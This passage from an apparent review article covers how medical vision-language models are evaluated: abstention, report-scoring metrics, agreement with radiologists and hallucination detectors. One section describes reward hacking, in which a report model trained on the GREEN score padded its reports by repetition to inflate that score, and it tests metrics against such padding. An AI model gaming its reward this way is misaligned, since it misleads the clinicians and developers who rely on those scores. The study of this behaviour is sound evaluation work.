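Removing the tumour slices changes the evidence, so it tests whether a model will answer "unsure" when the scan lacks the evidence for a diagnosis. A neuroradiologist who read 30 of these incomplete scans answered "unsure" for all of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate model on contrast scans, but it still gave a diagnosis for 58.9% of patients after the slices were removed. Explicitly telling GPT-5.4 to answer "unsure" when the evidence was insufficient reduced its rate of giving a diagnosis from 26.7% to 20.0%.

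The language of a question can also affect whether a model answers correctly. *Does Language Shift Break Medical Vision-Language Models?* (2026) examined 7,990 cases in which models answered a radiology question correctly in English but incorrectly in Indonesian. In 15.3% of these cases, the model switched between "yes" and "no".

### The format collapse that disappeared

A trustworthiness test can also fail because of its own software. In *Auditing Frontier Vision-Language Models for Trustworthy Medical VQA*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (April 2026) asked five models to draw a box around the relevant part of an image and then answer a question from the cropped region. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on closed questions from VQA-RAD fell from 39.9% to 0.0%, and 98.9% of its boxes were unreadable. The paper called this "format collapse".

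When the group revised the paper in July, they reported a fault in their parsing software and empty replies from the models' programming interfaces, which had produced the apparent collapse. In the new runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 73.0% of the same questions correctly from the full image and 64.9% after drawing its own box.

The effect of cropping to the correct box also reversed. Cropping improved every model's accuracy in April, but in July it lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 18.0 percentage points on the questions where the researchers applied it. Chen and colleagues suggest that a crop removes useful context, although they did not test this separately. Their explanation is plausible because judging whether a heart is enlarged, for example, requires comparing it with the width of the chest.

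The models still localised poorly in the revised study. The score is intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and correct boxes divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match. GPT-5.5 did best, averaging 0.24. It scored 0.44 on the largest quarter of targets but only 0.06 on the smallest.

In 56 requests that named a side, GPT-5.1 put the box on the wrong side 42 times, while GPT-5.5 never did. Random placement would be wrong about half the time, so GPT-5.1 may have been confusing the patient's left with the left of the image. In most radiology images, the patient's left appears on the right.

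Training a model only to answer questions can remove its ability to show where the evidence is in an image. After such training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on closed SLAKE questions rose from 64.6% to 77.1%, but it no longer drew a readable box for any of the 418 requests. When about 15% of the training examples included correct boxes, it scored 78.4% on the questions and 0.36 on localisation in images not used in training.

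### Testing the process as well as the answer

Doctors often receive evidence over time and change their minds as it arrives. Part of *MedBench v5* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a 63-task benchmark, simulates this by withholding key evidence from a case, inserting a contradiction, delaying a test result, or combining these changes. A judge model then checks whether the tested model notices missing information, asks useful questions, detects contradictions, updates its diagnosis, and bases its conclusion on the evidence provided.

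The multimodal part of this audit has only 15 cases, each in eight versions. When evidence was both missing and delayed, Gemini 3.5 Flash reached a firm diagnosis too early in 53% of cases, up from 0% in the unaltered versions. The rate rose from 0% to 33% for Claude Opus 4.7 and fell from 40% to 33% for GPT-5.5. In each model's final answers, the share of evidence that the case supported fell by only six points. A final answer can therefore look well supported even when the model committed to it too early.

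The results on contradictions are harder to interpret. Ding and colleagues report that contradiction detection was one of the steps most sensitive to their changes. But when they inserted a contradiction, the three models detected it 73% to 100% of the time. The low scores, down to 29%, came from versions in which they had only withheld or delayed evidence. They define the measure in terms of inserted contradictions, so it is unclear what the models missed in those versions.

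The group also tracked unsupported claims through each conversation. Withholding or delaying evidence barely changed how often models introduced such claims, but it made models more likely to carry them into later reasoning. This matters because a fabricated finding does more harm if the model then bases a diagnosis on it.

Automatic grading is a weakness of the wider benchmark. On 440 open-ended answers, the automatic scores had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with human ratings, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The three human raters agreed with one another much more closely.

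MedBench v5 includes privacy only as one of six kinds of attack in a safety test that also covers dangerous commands and medical misinformation. GPT-5.5 scored 96 out of 100 overall on that test and Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro scored 60.67, but these scores don't show how well either model protects patient information.

### Should all this become one score?

The dimensions don't all have the same kind of answer key:

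| What the test measures | Where the right answer comes from | What the researchers have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and calibration | Clinical key: tissue results, expert readings or report labels | How to count refusals |
| Fairness | The same clinical key, split by group | Which groups to compare and what should be equal |
| Stability | The model's own first answer | Which changes should make no difference |
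| Refusing unreadable images | A specialist can check whether enough evidence remains | How much evidence is enough |
| Harmful or rude requests | No clinical key | What the model should refuse |
| Privacy | Records can show whether an answer is true | When the model should refuse |
| Clinical process | The facts that the researchers withheld or altered | Which questions and updates count as good practice |

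A single score combines medical facts with these judgements, and simple averages can reward bad behaviour. Suppose a model refuses a share *r* of all requests at random and answers a share *u* of the remaining routine questions correctly. If safety is the share of harmful requests it refuses and usefulness is the share of routine questions it answers correctly, the average is

[*r* + (1 − *r*)*u*] ÷ 2

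With *u* = 0.6, a model that never refuses scores 0.30 and one that always refuses scores 0.50. A harmonic mean, which MedVIGIL's composite uses, gives both zero. But a model that refuses 44% of requests at random still gets a harmonic mean of 0.38, although it doesn't distinguish harmful requests from routine ones.

In CARES, LLaVA-Med refused about 30% of the harmful medical requests, by far the most of any model, but it also refused up to 90% of routine requests for medical advice. Subtracting one refusal rate from the other, as Nam and colleagues did for mammograms, accounts for both. LLaVA-Med's rate for harmful requests minus its rate for routine ones could be as low as −60 points, while a model that refuses at random would score zero.

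Averaging fairness into an overall score causes a similar problem. A model that finds 70% of pneumothoraces in men and 60% in women has a wider gap between the sexes than one that finds none, but is better for both groups.

Even without such extreme cases, the choice of weights can decide which model wins. Three of the models that Sabbaghziarani and colleagues tested on brain MRI each lead on at least one measure:

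| Measure | Gemma-4-12B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL2.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | **67.0%** | 56.3% | 56.7% |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.307 | **0.272** | 0.361 |
| Wrong with at least 80% confidence | **33.0%** | 36.0% | 42.6% |
| Invented findings in open-ended answers | 12.7% | 9.7% | **3.1%** |
| Declined unsuitable images | **75.0%** | 62.9% | 58.9% |

Gemma-4-12B led on three of the five measures, but it invented findings about four times as often as InternVL2.5-8B. A hospital choosing a model to draft reports might reasonably give that measure the most weight.

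## How is a generated report marked against a radiologist's report?

To count the findings that a model invents in a report, researchers need something to compare the report with. They usually use the reference report, and they automate the comparison because a test may include thousands of drafts. Suppose the reference report is "Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." A model might write any of these drafts:

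- **Wrong side:** "Small right pleural effusion. No pneumothorax."
- **Lost "no":** "Small left pleural effusion. Pneumothorax."
- **Omitted negative:** "Small left pleural effusion."
- **Reworded:** "Left pleural fluid, small. Pneumothorax is absent."

Only the reworded draft is both correct and complete. The draft that lost its "no" is the most dangerous, because it invents a pneumothorax.

### From shared words to shared findings

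The oldest of the common methods, BLEU, comes from machine translation. It calculates what share of the draft's single words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, also appear in the reference. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the score if the draft is shorter than the reference. For the wrong-side draft, this gives

(5/6 × 3/5 × 2/4 × 1/3)^¼ ≈ 0.54

The reworded draft scores 0 because it has no run of three words in common with the reference.

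Label matching ignores the wording of the reports. Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) trained CheXbert, a language model that reads a report and assigns the same 14 labels as the older CheXpert software. Researchers run it on both reports and calculate F1 from the positive labels. The labels include pleural effusion but not its side or size, so a draft that differs only in putting the effusion on the wrong side gets full marks.

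*RadGraph* (2021) keeps more detail by turning each report into a network of words and links. Each word names either a body part or an observation that is present, absent or uncertain. *Error Correction in Radiology Reports* (2024) explains that a link can mean that one observation suggests another, that an observation is located at a body part, or that one word modifies another. The score is the average of two F1 values, one for words and one for links, according to *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering*.

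The example reference has five such words and three links. When the draft loses its "no", "pneumothorax" changes from absent to present, but the other four words and all three links still match, so the score is (0.8 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.90. The reworded draft scores lower, at 0.57, even though it only replaces "effusion" with the harmless synonym "fluid", because one word and two links no longer match.

RadFact, introduced in *MAIRA-2* (2024), uses a language model to split the generated report and the radiologist's report into sentences with one finding each, then check whether the other report supports each sentence. Precision is the share of the generated report's sentences that the radiologist's report supports, and recall is the share of the radiologist's sentences that the generated report supports. RadFact can handle synonyms, but it counts every unsupported sentence equally, however serious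 it is. MAIRA-2, the report-writing model in that paper, had a precision of 57% on PadChest, a collection of chest X-rays.

*GREEN* (2024) has a language model list the draft's errors in six categories: a false finding, a missing finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison that the reference does not make, and a missing statement about change. The model also marks each error as clinically significant or insignificant. The score is

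matched findings ÷ (matched findings + significant errors)

This separates significant errors from trivial ones, but a significant error about a rib counts as much as one that puts the patient's life at risk.

Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, therefore give each abnormal finding a weight *w*: 1 if it is urgent, 0.5 if it would change the patient's care, 0.25 if it is only worth recording, and 0 if it is expected. The weight depends on the patient. Calcium in the aorta gets 0 for a 75-year-old but may get 0.5 for a 25-year-old. A matched finding earns *w* × *w* ÷ (*w* + *a*), where *a* is 0.5 for each significant mistake in its description. The score is then

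(credit for matched findings − weight of false findings) ÷ weight of the reference findings

A further formula keeps negative results above −1. A report that lists no abnormal findings scores 0 when the patient has some, so a negative score means the draft is worse than one that lists none.

If the effusion has a weight of 0.5, the wrong-side draft scores 0.25 ÷ 0.5 = 0.50. If the language model labels the false pneumothorax urgent, it has a weight of 1, which outweighs the credit for the effusion and gives a score of −0.33.

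The table shows every score, assuming that the software reads each sentence correctly. RadFact's precision and recall are combined into an F1.

| Draft | BLEU | CheXbert | RadGraph | RadFact | GREEN | CRIMSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong side | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lost "no" | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.33 |
| Omitted negative | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.50 or 1.00 | 1.00 |
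| Reworded | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

CRIMSON is the only one of the six that penalises the wrong side, penalises the false pneumothorax more heavily and gives the reworded draft full marks. But it also gives full marks to the draft that omits the negative finding, because Baharoon and colleagues exclude normal findings, which radiologists mention or omit as a matter of style. If a doctor ordered the X-ray to check for a pneumothorax, "no pneumothorax" is the most important sentence in the report. GREEN's score for this draft depends on whether the language model labels the omission as significant.

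### How RadMatch counts errors

*RadMatch*, from the French company Raidium, includes normal findings and keeps a record of every decision, so that a radiologist can trace each error to the sentences that caused it. It works in four steps:

1. **Extract.** A language model splits each report into single findings and notes whether each is normal or abnormal, its side, any measurements and any change over time. It also puts the finding in one of four tiers: critical, urgent, notable or routine.
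2. **Match.** The language model pairs findings about the same abnormality in the same organ, even if the reports contradict each other. "Moderate pulmonary edema" and "no pulmonary edema" form a pair, so the contradiction counts as one error instead of an omission plus an invention.
3. **Grade.** Fixed rules and the language model compare each pair on ten attributes, such as side, severity and certainty. A difference is major if it would change the patient's care.
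4. **Count.** The main score, sER, is the number of errors in the top three tiers.

As a formula, with *E* as the set of errors,

sER = Σ 1[tier(*e*) is critical, urgent or notable], summed over every *e* in *E*

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An error in a matched pair takes the higher tier of the two findings.

In the paper's example, the doctor ordered the scan to rule out a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung:

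| Reference report | Draft | Verdict | Tier | Counts in sER? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pulmonary embolism | — | Missing | Critical | Yes |
| Moderate pulmonary edema | No pulmonary edema | Incorrect | Urgent | Yes |
| — | Right middle lobe pneumonia | Unsupported | Urgent | Yes |
| Moderate bilateral pleural effusions | Small right and moderate left pleural effusions | Partly correct | Notable | No |
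| Mild cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | Mild cardiomegaly | Correct | Notable | No |
| Stable thoracic spondylosis (wear in the spine) | Worsening thoracic spondylosis | Incorrect | Routine | No |

The draft has two missed findings and one unsupported finding, so sER = 2 + 1 = 3. The edema counts as missed even though the draft listed it as absent instead of leaving it out. The omitted "no pulmonary embolism" is critical only because it answers the doctor's question. On a scan ordered for another reason, it could be routine, and omitting it would not be penalized.

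### Findings that the radiologist left out

RadMatch treats any abnormality that the reference report does not mention as absent. The pneumonia in the example therefore counts as an error even if it is visible in the scan. All answer keys taken from reports have this problem. In one real case, a model reported a catheter running through the oesophagus into the stomach of a patient on a breathing tube. RadMatch counted this as a significant error because the reference did not mention a catheter. Such patients often have feeding tubes, and the developers point out that a radiologist who thinks the tube was there can find this decision in the record and overrule it.

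The rule is more lenient towards statements that report normal findings. If the draft adds "no rib fracture" and the reference doesn't mention the ribs, there is no penalty, even if a rib is broken. A draft can therefore rule out any disease the radiologist didn't mention without being penalised.

Reference reports can also be wrong about what they do mention. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* describes a study in which radiologists found 0.10 clinically significant errors per original report and 0.29 per report from an older AI model. Finding such errors requires checking the report against the image.

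### Do the scores agree with radiologists?

Researchers test a scoring method by having radiologists mark some of the same drafts. The most widely used collection, ReXVal, pairs each of 50 chest X-ray reports with four drafts. The drafts are other patients' reports, chosen for their similarity to the reference. Six radiologists counted the errors in each draft, using the six categories that GREEN later adopted.

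Researchers usually measure agreement with Kendall's τ. Ignoring ties, this is the share of pairs of drafts that the method and the radiologists rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship. On ReXVal, the radiologists' τ with one another was 0.81 for the total number of errors. The τ with the radiologists was 0.35 for BLEU, 0.63 for GREEN and 0.79 for RadMatch.

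These figures are less impressive than they look, because counting the words in each draft gives 0.59, slightly better than RadGraph's 0.57. Longer drafts in this collection tend to have more errors, so a method can do fairly well without assessing their content.

The radiologists also agreed much less on individual types of error than on totals. *ReEvalMed* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) calculated the correlation between pairs of radiologists for each type, which ranged from 0.12 to 0.55 for significant errors and was never above 0.32 for insignificant ones. Agreement on totals was probably high because it is easy to see that one draft is much worse than another.

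ReEvalMed instead tests one change at a time. It has 400 pairs of reports in which a language model altered a single aspect, and clinicians checked whether the change mattered. "No evidence of pneumothorax" becomes "Pneumothorax is present" in a serious case, while "No pleural effusion is seen" becomes "There is no definite pleural effusion" in a harmless one. A good method should give low scores to serious changes and high scores to harmless ones. These are average scores out of 100:

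| Method | Serious location error | Harmless location change | Serious error in a negative | Harmless change to a negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 88.0 | 57.2 | 83.0 | 24.9 |
| CheXbert | 99.9 | 95.4 | 69.2 | 83.8 |
| RadGraph | 90.5 | 61.3 | 89.2 | 39.1 |
| GREEN | 66.6 | 78.2 | 80.6 | 82.5 |

BLEU and RadGraph scored serious errors higher than harmless changes, but the test's design exaggerates this difference. Li and colleagues kept most of the surrounding text in the serious cases and cut much of it in the harmless ones, so any method that measures how much of the text matches would favour the serious errors. Each cell also had only about ten pairs.

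A retest by Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Scores*, shows the effect more clearly. They chose a cut-off for each method and counted how often it classified serious and harmless changes correctly. Random guessing would get about half of each right, but BLEU got 19.0% and RadGraph 28.5%. Scores this far below chance mean the two methods were responding to something consistent in the test, most likely the amount of unchanged text. RadFact classified 80.0% of the serious changes and 56.0% of the harmless ones correctly, while CRIMSON classified 75.0% and 80.5% correctly.

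Lu and colleagues also asked general-purpose language models to judge the changes directly. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 (2025) caught 98.5% of the serious errors but accepted only 42.5% of the harmless changes, so it would penalise many good drafts for their wording. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) did best, catching 91.5% of the serious errors and accepting 84.0% of the harmless changes. Asking the models to list the differences before judging each one raised GPT-5.1's acceptance of harmless changes to 69.5% but lowered Claude's to 51.0%.

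### Planted errors that radiologists considered harmless

ReXVal and ReEvalMed cover only chest X-rays. *RadMatch* introduces MetricEval-BodyCT to test scoring methods on CT reports, which are longer and contain more measurements. The benchmark uses 100 reports, half on the chest and half on the abdomen and pelvis. Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote each report three times and planted up to seven errors in each version, all intended to be clinically significant. Two radiologists read each of the 300 versions without knowing where the errors were.

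The two radiologists logged 1,582 errors, counting an error twice if both noticed it. There were 1,072 planted errors, so they could have logged 2,144, and their total was about three quarters of that.

Of the logged errors, 57% were hallucinations, meaning that the draft added a finding. The radiologists judged only 29% of all logged errors to be significant. The share was the same for hallucinations, although the team had planned every one to matter. The developers explain that an added finding is often benign. For example, if a model invents a small kidney cyst, the patient's treatment may not change.

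The 71% figure shows that a raw count of fabricated findings can be a misleading measure of danger, and that a language model's classification of errors as significant can differ greatly from a radiologist's. It does not show that most hallucinations in real drafts are harmless, because a language model was instructed to insert these.

The radiologists also differed among themselves about what was significant. Their τ was 0.69 for the total number of errors but only 0.40 for significant ones. They agreed best on the number of hallucinations and of measurement errors (0.82 for both), and much less on errors in describing a finding's character (0.48). The table compares the methods, with a last row for simply asking RadMatch's language model how many significant errors a draft contains:

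| | ReXVal, all errors | MetricEval-BodyCT, all errors | MetricEval-BodyCT, significant errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists with each other | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| RadMatch | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| CRIMSON | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| RadFact | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| RadGraph | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| BLEU | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| One direct question | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.42 |

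RadMatch agreed with the radiologists on significant errors about as well as they agreed with each other, but their own agreement was only 0.40, which is a low standard. The direct question did about as well on two of the measures and better on the third. Splitting reports into findings therefore doesn't make the ranking more accurate, but it does let someone check the result.

Three radiologists checked 1,091 of RadMatch's decisions on 60 studies. They confirmed 98.5% of its matches and agreed that 93.6% of the errors it counted were errors. But they agreed that only 75 of the 100 errors it labeled significant were significant, so RadMatch tends to overstate how serious errors are. The radiologists could see RadMatch's decisions before making their own, which may have raised their agreement with it.

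Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026) rank the methods differently in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities*. On reports covering nine imaging modalities, they found that GREEN's scores agreed with experts' better than CRIMSON's did. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, τ was 0.42 for GREEN and 0.22 for CRIMSON. Baharoon and colleagues designed CRIMSON for chest X-rays, which may explain its weaker agreement here, but not why it did better than GREEN on body CT.

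The choice of language model may explain more. Bologna and colleagues ran both methods on the same general-purpose models, whereas GREEN's own released model is much smaller. RadMatch's scores also depend on the language model it uses. On the CT drafts, RadMatch counted 2.2 to 2.9 errors per report with most models, but 11.0 with the small MedGemma 1.5 4B, often because that model failed to match findings correctly. RadMatch scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same language model.

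### Gaming the score with longer reports

Developers sometimes use a scoring method as a reward in training, which rewards the model for exploiting the method's weaknesses. When one team trained a report-writing model with GREEN as the reward, its reports became up to 2.5 times as long, mostly through repetition.

GREEN divides the number of matched findings by the number of matched findings plus significant errors, so repeating correct findings can raise a draft's score. A draft with two matched findings and one significant error scores 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67. If the draft repeats both correct findings and the language model counts them again, the score rises to 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80, although the error is still there.

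The *RadMatch* team tested this by padding the 200 ReXVal drafts in three ways:

| Padding | Change in GREEN score (higher is better) | Change in RadMatch errors per report (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole draft repeated | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Five generic normal statements | −0.06 | +0.08 |
| Three hedged abnormal statements | −0.32 | +2.33 |

Repeating findings did not improve a report's RadMatch score, because RadMatch counts only errors and a repeated finding matches the same reference finding again. But RadMatch does not penalise useless text either. A report with a page of correct statements about normal findings can get the same score as one that states the important finding in a single line, even though a doctor would much prefer the second.

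### A report written without looking at the image

A count of errors means little without knowing how many a very simple method would make. Radiologists often start from a normal template, a standard report that describes a healthy patient, and edit it. The *RadMatch* team built one such template for each dataset and submitted the same text for every patient. They then compared it with 13 CT models and 10 chest X-ray models on seven datasets, using RadMatch to count the significant errors per report:

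| Dataset | Template | Best model | Best model's errors | Missed | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-ray) | 2.53 | CheXagent-2 3B | 2.08 | 1.45 | 0.63 |
| CheXpert Plus (chest X-ray) | 2.98 | MAIRA-2 | 2.19 | 2.00 | 0.19 |
| IU-Xray (chest X-ray) | 0.38 | MAIRA-2 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| CT-RATE (chest CT) | 2.11 | NV-Reason-CT | 1.67 | 1.29 | 0.38 |
| CTRG-Chest (chest CT) | 2.39 | CT-CHAT | 2.63 | 2.26 | 0.37 |
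| Merlin-CT (abdominal CT) | 5.34 | nnFoundationViT | 5.38 | 4.07 | 1.31 |
| AMOS-MM (abdominal CT) | 2.41 | NV-Reason-CT | 2.79 | 2.24 | 0.55 |

Reports from most CT models contained more significant errors than a template written without the image. Of 41 combinations of CT model and dataset, 38 were statistically worse than the template and only two were better, both on CT-RATE. Chest X-ray models did somewhat better, and 6 of their 30 combinations beat the template.

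The template also helps compare scores across datasets. *TransXplainRRG* (Mondal, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports GREEN scores of 0.327 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.605 on IU-Xray for the same model. IU-Xray contains mostly normal X-rays, and even the template averages only 0.38 errors per report there, so the higher score probably reflects easier cases.

On Merlin-CT, the template conveyed 1% of the significant findings and nnFoundationViT conveyed 24.5%. The two had nearly the same number of errors only because the model also made 1.31 unsupported claims per report. RadMatch counts a missed tumour and an invented one equally, but a radiologist may find it easier to delete a false claim than to notice something the draft left out, so the error counts don't show that hospitals would be safer with the template. If an unsupported claim counted half as much as a missed finding, 7 of the 41 CT combinations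 would beat the template, and if it counted a quarter as much, 13 would. The team suggests measuring how much time radiologists save by editing each kind of draft, which would be a better basis for choosing the weights.

Some of the unsupported claims could also be true findings that the radiologist left out. The best model on Merlin-CT would tie with the template if just 3% of its unsupported claims no longer counted as errors. The figure is 43% on CTRG-Chest and 69% on AMOS-MM, which is hard to explain by omissions alone.

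Many of the claims seem to reflect what a model usually reports rather than what the scan shows. CT-CHAT reported atelectasis in 57% of the CT-RATE studies whose reference report mentioned it, but also in 49% of those whose reference report did not. For NV-Reason-CT, the figures were 47% and 11%. Merlin, a model for abdominal CT, produced the clearest fabrications. It reported a hysterectomy, the surgical removal of the uterus, in 86% of the Merlin-CT studies whose reference report described a prostate.

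## Can unsupported report text be detected without a reference report?

The scoring methods in the last section compare a draft with a radiologist's report. For a new patient, that report doesn't exist yet because the model is drafting it. Writing style doesn't help either, since a fabricated finding reads as fluently as a true one. *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which radiologists found clinically significant errors in the AI draft but not in the human report for 22.8% of cases.

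Suppose a model drafts a report on the X-ray with the small left effusion and the large right bulla, and writes, "There is a small right apical pneumothorax." The sentence is false because the model has mistaken the bulla for a pneumothorax. Software can check the sentence without a reference report in several ways:

- have the model write the report ten more times and count how many versions mention a pneumothorax;
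- read the model's internal activations as it writes the sentence;
- give the X-ray and the sentence to a classifier that has learned from true and falsified sentences;
- ask a second vision-language model how likely a pneumothorax is;
- blur the top of the right lung and see whether the model still reports a pneumothorax.

### Writing the report again

In *RadFlag*, Zhang, Sambara and colleagues (2024) generated one draft report at a low temperature (the setting that controls how much a model's output varies) and ten more reports at a higher temperature. GPT-4 then counted how many of the ten supported each sentence of the draft. For MedVersa, one of two report-writing models they tested, they flagged any sentence supported by fewer than six reports. They chose this cut-off on 300 separate reports so that it would rarely flag a true sentence. Both models are old and the results are dated,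 but the method still works with any model whose temperature the user can set.

On 208 test reports, 73% of the sentences RadFlag flagged were hallucinations, but it flagged only 28% of all hallucinated sentences. Deleting every flagged sentence would have reduced the share of hallucinated sentences only from 37% to 31%.

Zhang and colleagues also flagged whole reports that contained at least two flagged sentences:

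| MedVersa reports | Number | Hallucinations per report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 57 | 4.2 | about 239 |
| Accepted | 151 | 1.9 | about 287 |

The flagged reports were clearly worse, but the accepted ones contained more hallucinations in total, so a doctor who checked only the flagged reports would miss more than half of them.

RadFlag did especially badly on statements about the pleura, the category that includes pneumothorax, where it caught 9 of 72 hallucinations. It caught 54 of 141 about tubes and other devices. (The paper's breakdown by category swaps two column headings, but the totals show which is which.)

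A model that mistakes a bulla for a pneumothorax may well make that mistake in most of the ten reports, and RadFlag would then not flag the sentence. Text-only models also repeat their mistakes. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that a small Llama model gave the same answer in all ten runs for about 12% of its hallucinations.

Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, tested repetition on questions about medical images. They asked each question 15 times, grouped answers with the same meaning, and calculated

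entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₁₀ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*. The entropy is zero if all 15 answers agree. On one set of 500 questions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 59.0% to 79.0% when they kept only the 305 questions with an entropy of at most 0.3.

Most of that gain came from the filter removing 114 of the 125 questions about abnormalities, which GPT-4o rarely got right, while keeping most of the easy ones about the type of scan. Even if accuracy within each type of question had stayed the same, the overall figure would have risen to about 73%. GPT-4.1 answered the abnormality questions more consistently, and 31 of them passed the filter, but it got only three right.

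RadFlag's labels came from reference reports. GPT-4 labelled a sentence as a hallucination if the report did not fully support it, so a correct finding that the report omitted could be labelled a hallucination. GPT-4's labels matched those of clinicians on 84% of 547 sentences. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that using GPT-4 both to run the detector and to produce the labels may have inflated their results.

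The rules for partial matches also differ. If the draft has "mild" heart enlargement and the reference has "moderate", the draft's sentence counts as a hallucination. But when RadFlag compares the draft with the ten extra reports, "moderate" counts as support for "mild". RadFlag is therefore likely to miss severity errors even when the extra reports give a different severity.

### Reading the model's internal states

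A model that repeats a mistake may still process it differently from a true statement. In *ReXTrust*, Hardy, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to give each finding a risk of hallucination between 0 and 1, using MedVersa's hidden states (internal activations) from one middle layer. In one case, MedVersa reported a small right apical pneumothorax that the reference report did not support, and the network gave it a risk of 0.89.

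ReXTrust had an AUROC (also called AUC) of 0.875, meaning it gave a random hallucinated finding a higher risk score than a random true one seven times out of eight. RadFlag scored 0.800 on the same findings, and a weighted combination of the two scored 0.882. AUROC doesn't show what share of warnings would be correct, because that also depends on the cut-off for a warning and how common hallucinations are.

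These 2024 results are also dated, and they were weaker for some dangerous findings. ReXTrust's F1 was 0.84 for statements about pleural effusion but 0.62 for pneumothorax and 0.58 for tubes. Even these figures exclude findings to which it gave intermediate risk scores.

The comparison also favours ReXTrust because it was trained on the same kind of label used in the test, and RadFlag was not. GPT-4o produced these labels by comparing MedVersa's findings with reference reports, so ReXTrust could do well partly by learning which kinds of statement radiologists tend to leave out. It could learn this from the wording, since hidden states contain information about the words. Hardy and colleagues did not compare ReXTrust with a classifier trained only on the words.

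Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, ran a stricter comparison on text-only models. Adding a model's hidden states to the combined signals available from its output raised AUROC by only about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. Hidden states may add more when a model has an image, but ReXTrust's lead over RadFlag doesn't show how much.

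It may be possible to train such a detector without reference reports. *CLOSE* (2026) trained one for everyday photographs using four automatic signals instead of labels, and it reached 90–94% of the performance of a scorer trained with labels. Any such method still needs access to the model's internals, which companies such as OpenAI don't give to hospitals.

### Learning from falsified sentences

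In *Fact-Checking of AI-Generated Reports*, Mahmood, Machado Reyes and colleagues (2023) built the first checker that compares a report sentence with the X-ray itself, which RadFlag and ReXTrust do not do. They falsified real chest X-ray reports by adding a finding, exchanging one finding for another, or reversing one (for example, changing "There is pneumothorax" to "There is no pneumothorax"). They then trained a classifier to tell real sentences from false ones, given the image and the sentence.

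The checker was right on 84% of test sentences. About 72% of the sentences in the results were real, so a checker that accepted every sentence would have scored about 72%.

The researchers then used it to delete suspicious sentences from 198 reports written by an AI model. They measured whether each edited report was closer in meaning to the radiologist's. It was closer in 60 cases, unchanged in 55 and further away in 83. Their quality score nevertheless came out positive, because it counts unchanged reports as successes:

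(60 + 55 − 83) ÷ 198 ≈ 16%

Without the unchanged reports, the figure would be −12%. A report can diverge from the radiologist's wording without becoming clinically worse, but these results give little reason to delete sentences automatically.

A later version by some of the same researchers also checks where a finding is. In *Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports*, Mahmood, Machado-Reyes and colleagues (2025) created over 27 million examples from reports and marked image regions. For an X-ray with edema, false examples could be "no edema", edema in the wrong place, or a lung cyst. The checker predicts whether a finding is real and draws a box around it.

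The new checker's accuracy was 90–94% on four datasets, but false examples greatly outnumber real ones in this collection. On one of the datasets, MS-CXR, the new checker scored 94%, while a checker that rejected every finding would score about 91% if the test questions had the same mix of false and real examples as the whole dataset.

The paper reports a concordance of 0.997 between the errors that the checker estimated and those found with the reference annotations, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers calculated it from averages for each of seven report-writing models on each dataset. If the checker missed one false finding in every report but also wrongly rejected one true finding, the mistakes would roughly cancel out in the average. The result therefore supports using the checker to compare models, but it is weak evidence that the checker can find the false sentence in one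 patient's report.

Falsified sentences also differ from the mistakes models make. Random substitution often produces a finding that looks nothing like the image, whereas a model might report a pneumothorax where there is a bulla. Some training examples may also be wrong, because the software can insert a finding that is visible in the image but missing from the radiologist's report, which trains the checker to reject a correct finding. The 2025 checker doesn't cover omissions or errors of severity.

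### Asking a second model about the image

Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026), in *RadRef*, published in November, use existing models instead of training a checker. They ask MedGemma-27B about 69 possible findings, each in two opposite ways, such as "Is a pneumothorax present?" and "Is the chest free of a pneumothorax?" If *p* and *a* are the probabilities of "yes" to the two questions, the estimated probability of the finding is

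(*p* + 1 − *a*) ÷ 2

If a model tends to answer "yes" to everything, its estimated probability is near one half instead of confidently wrong. A second model, RadVLM-7B, then writes five free-form descriptions of the X-ray. RadRef uses either the estimated probability or the share of descriptions that mention the finding, whichever is higher.

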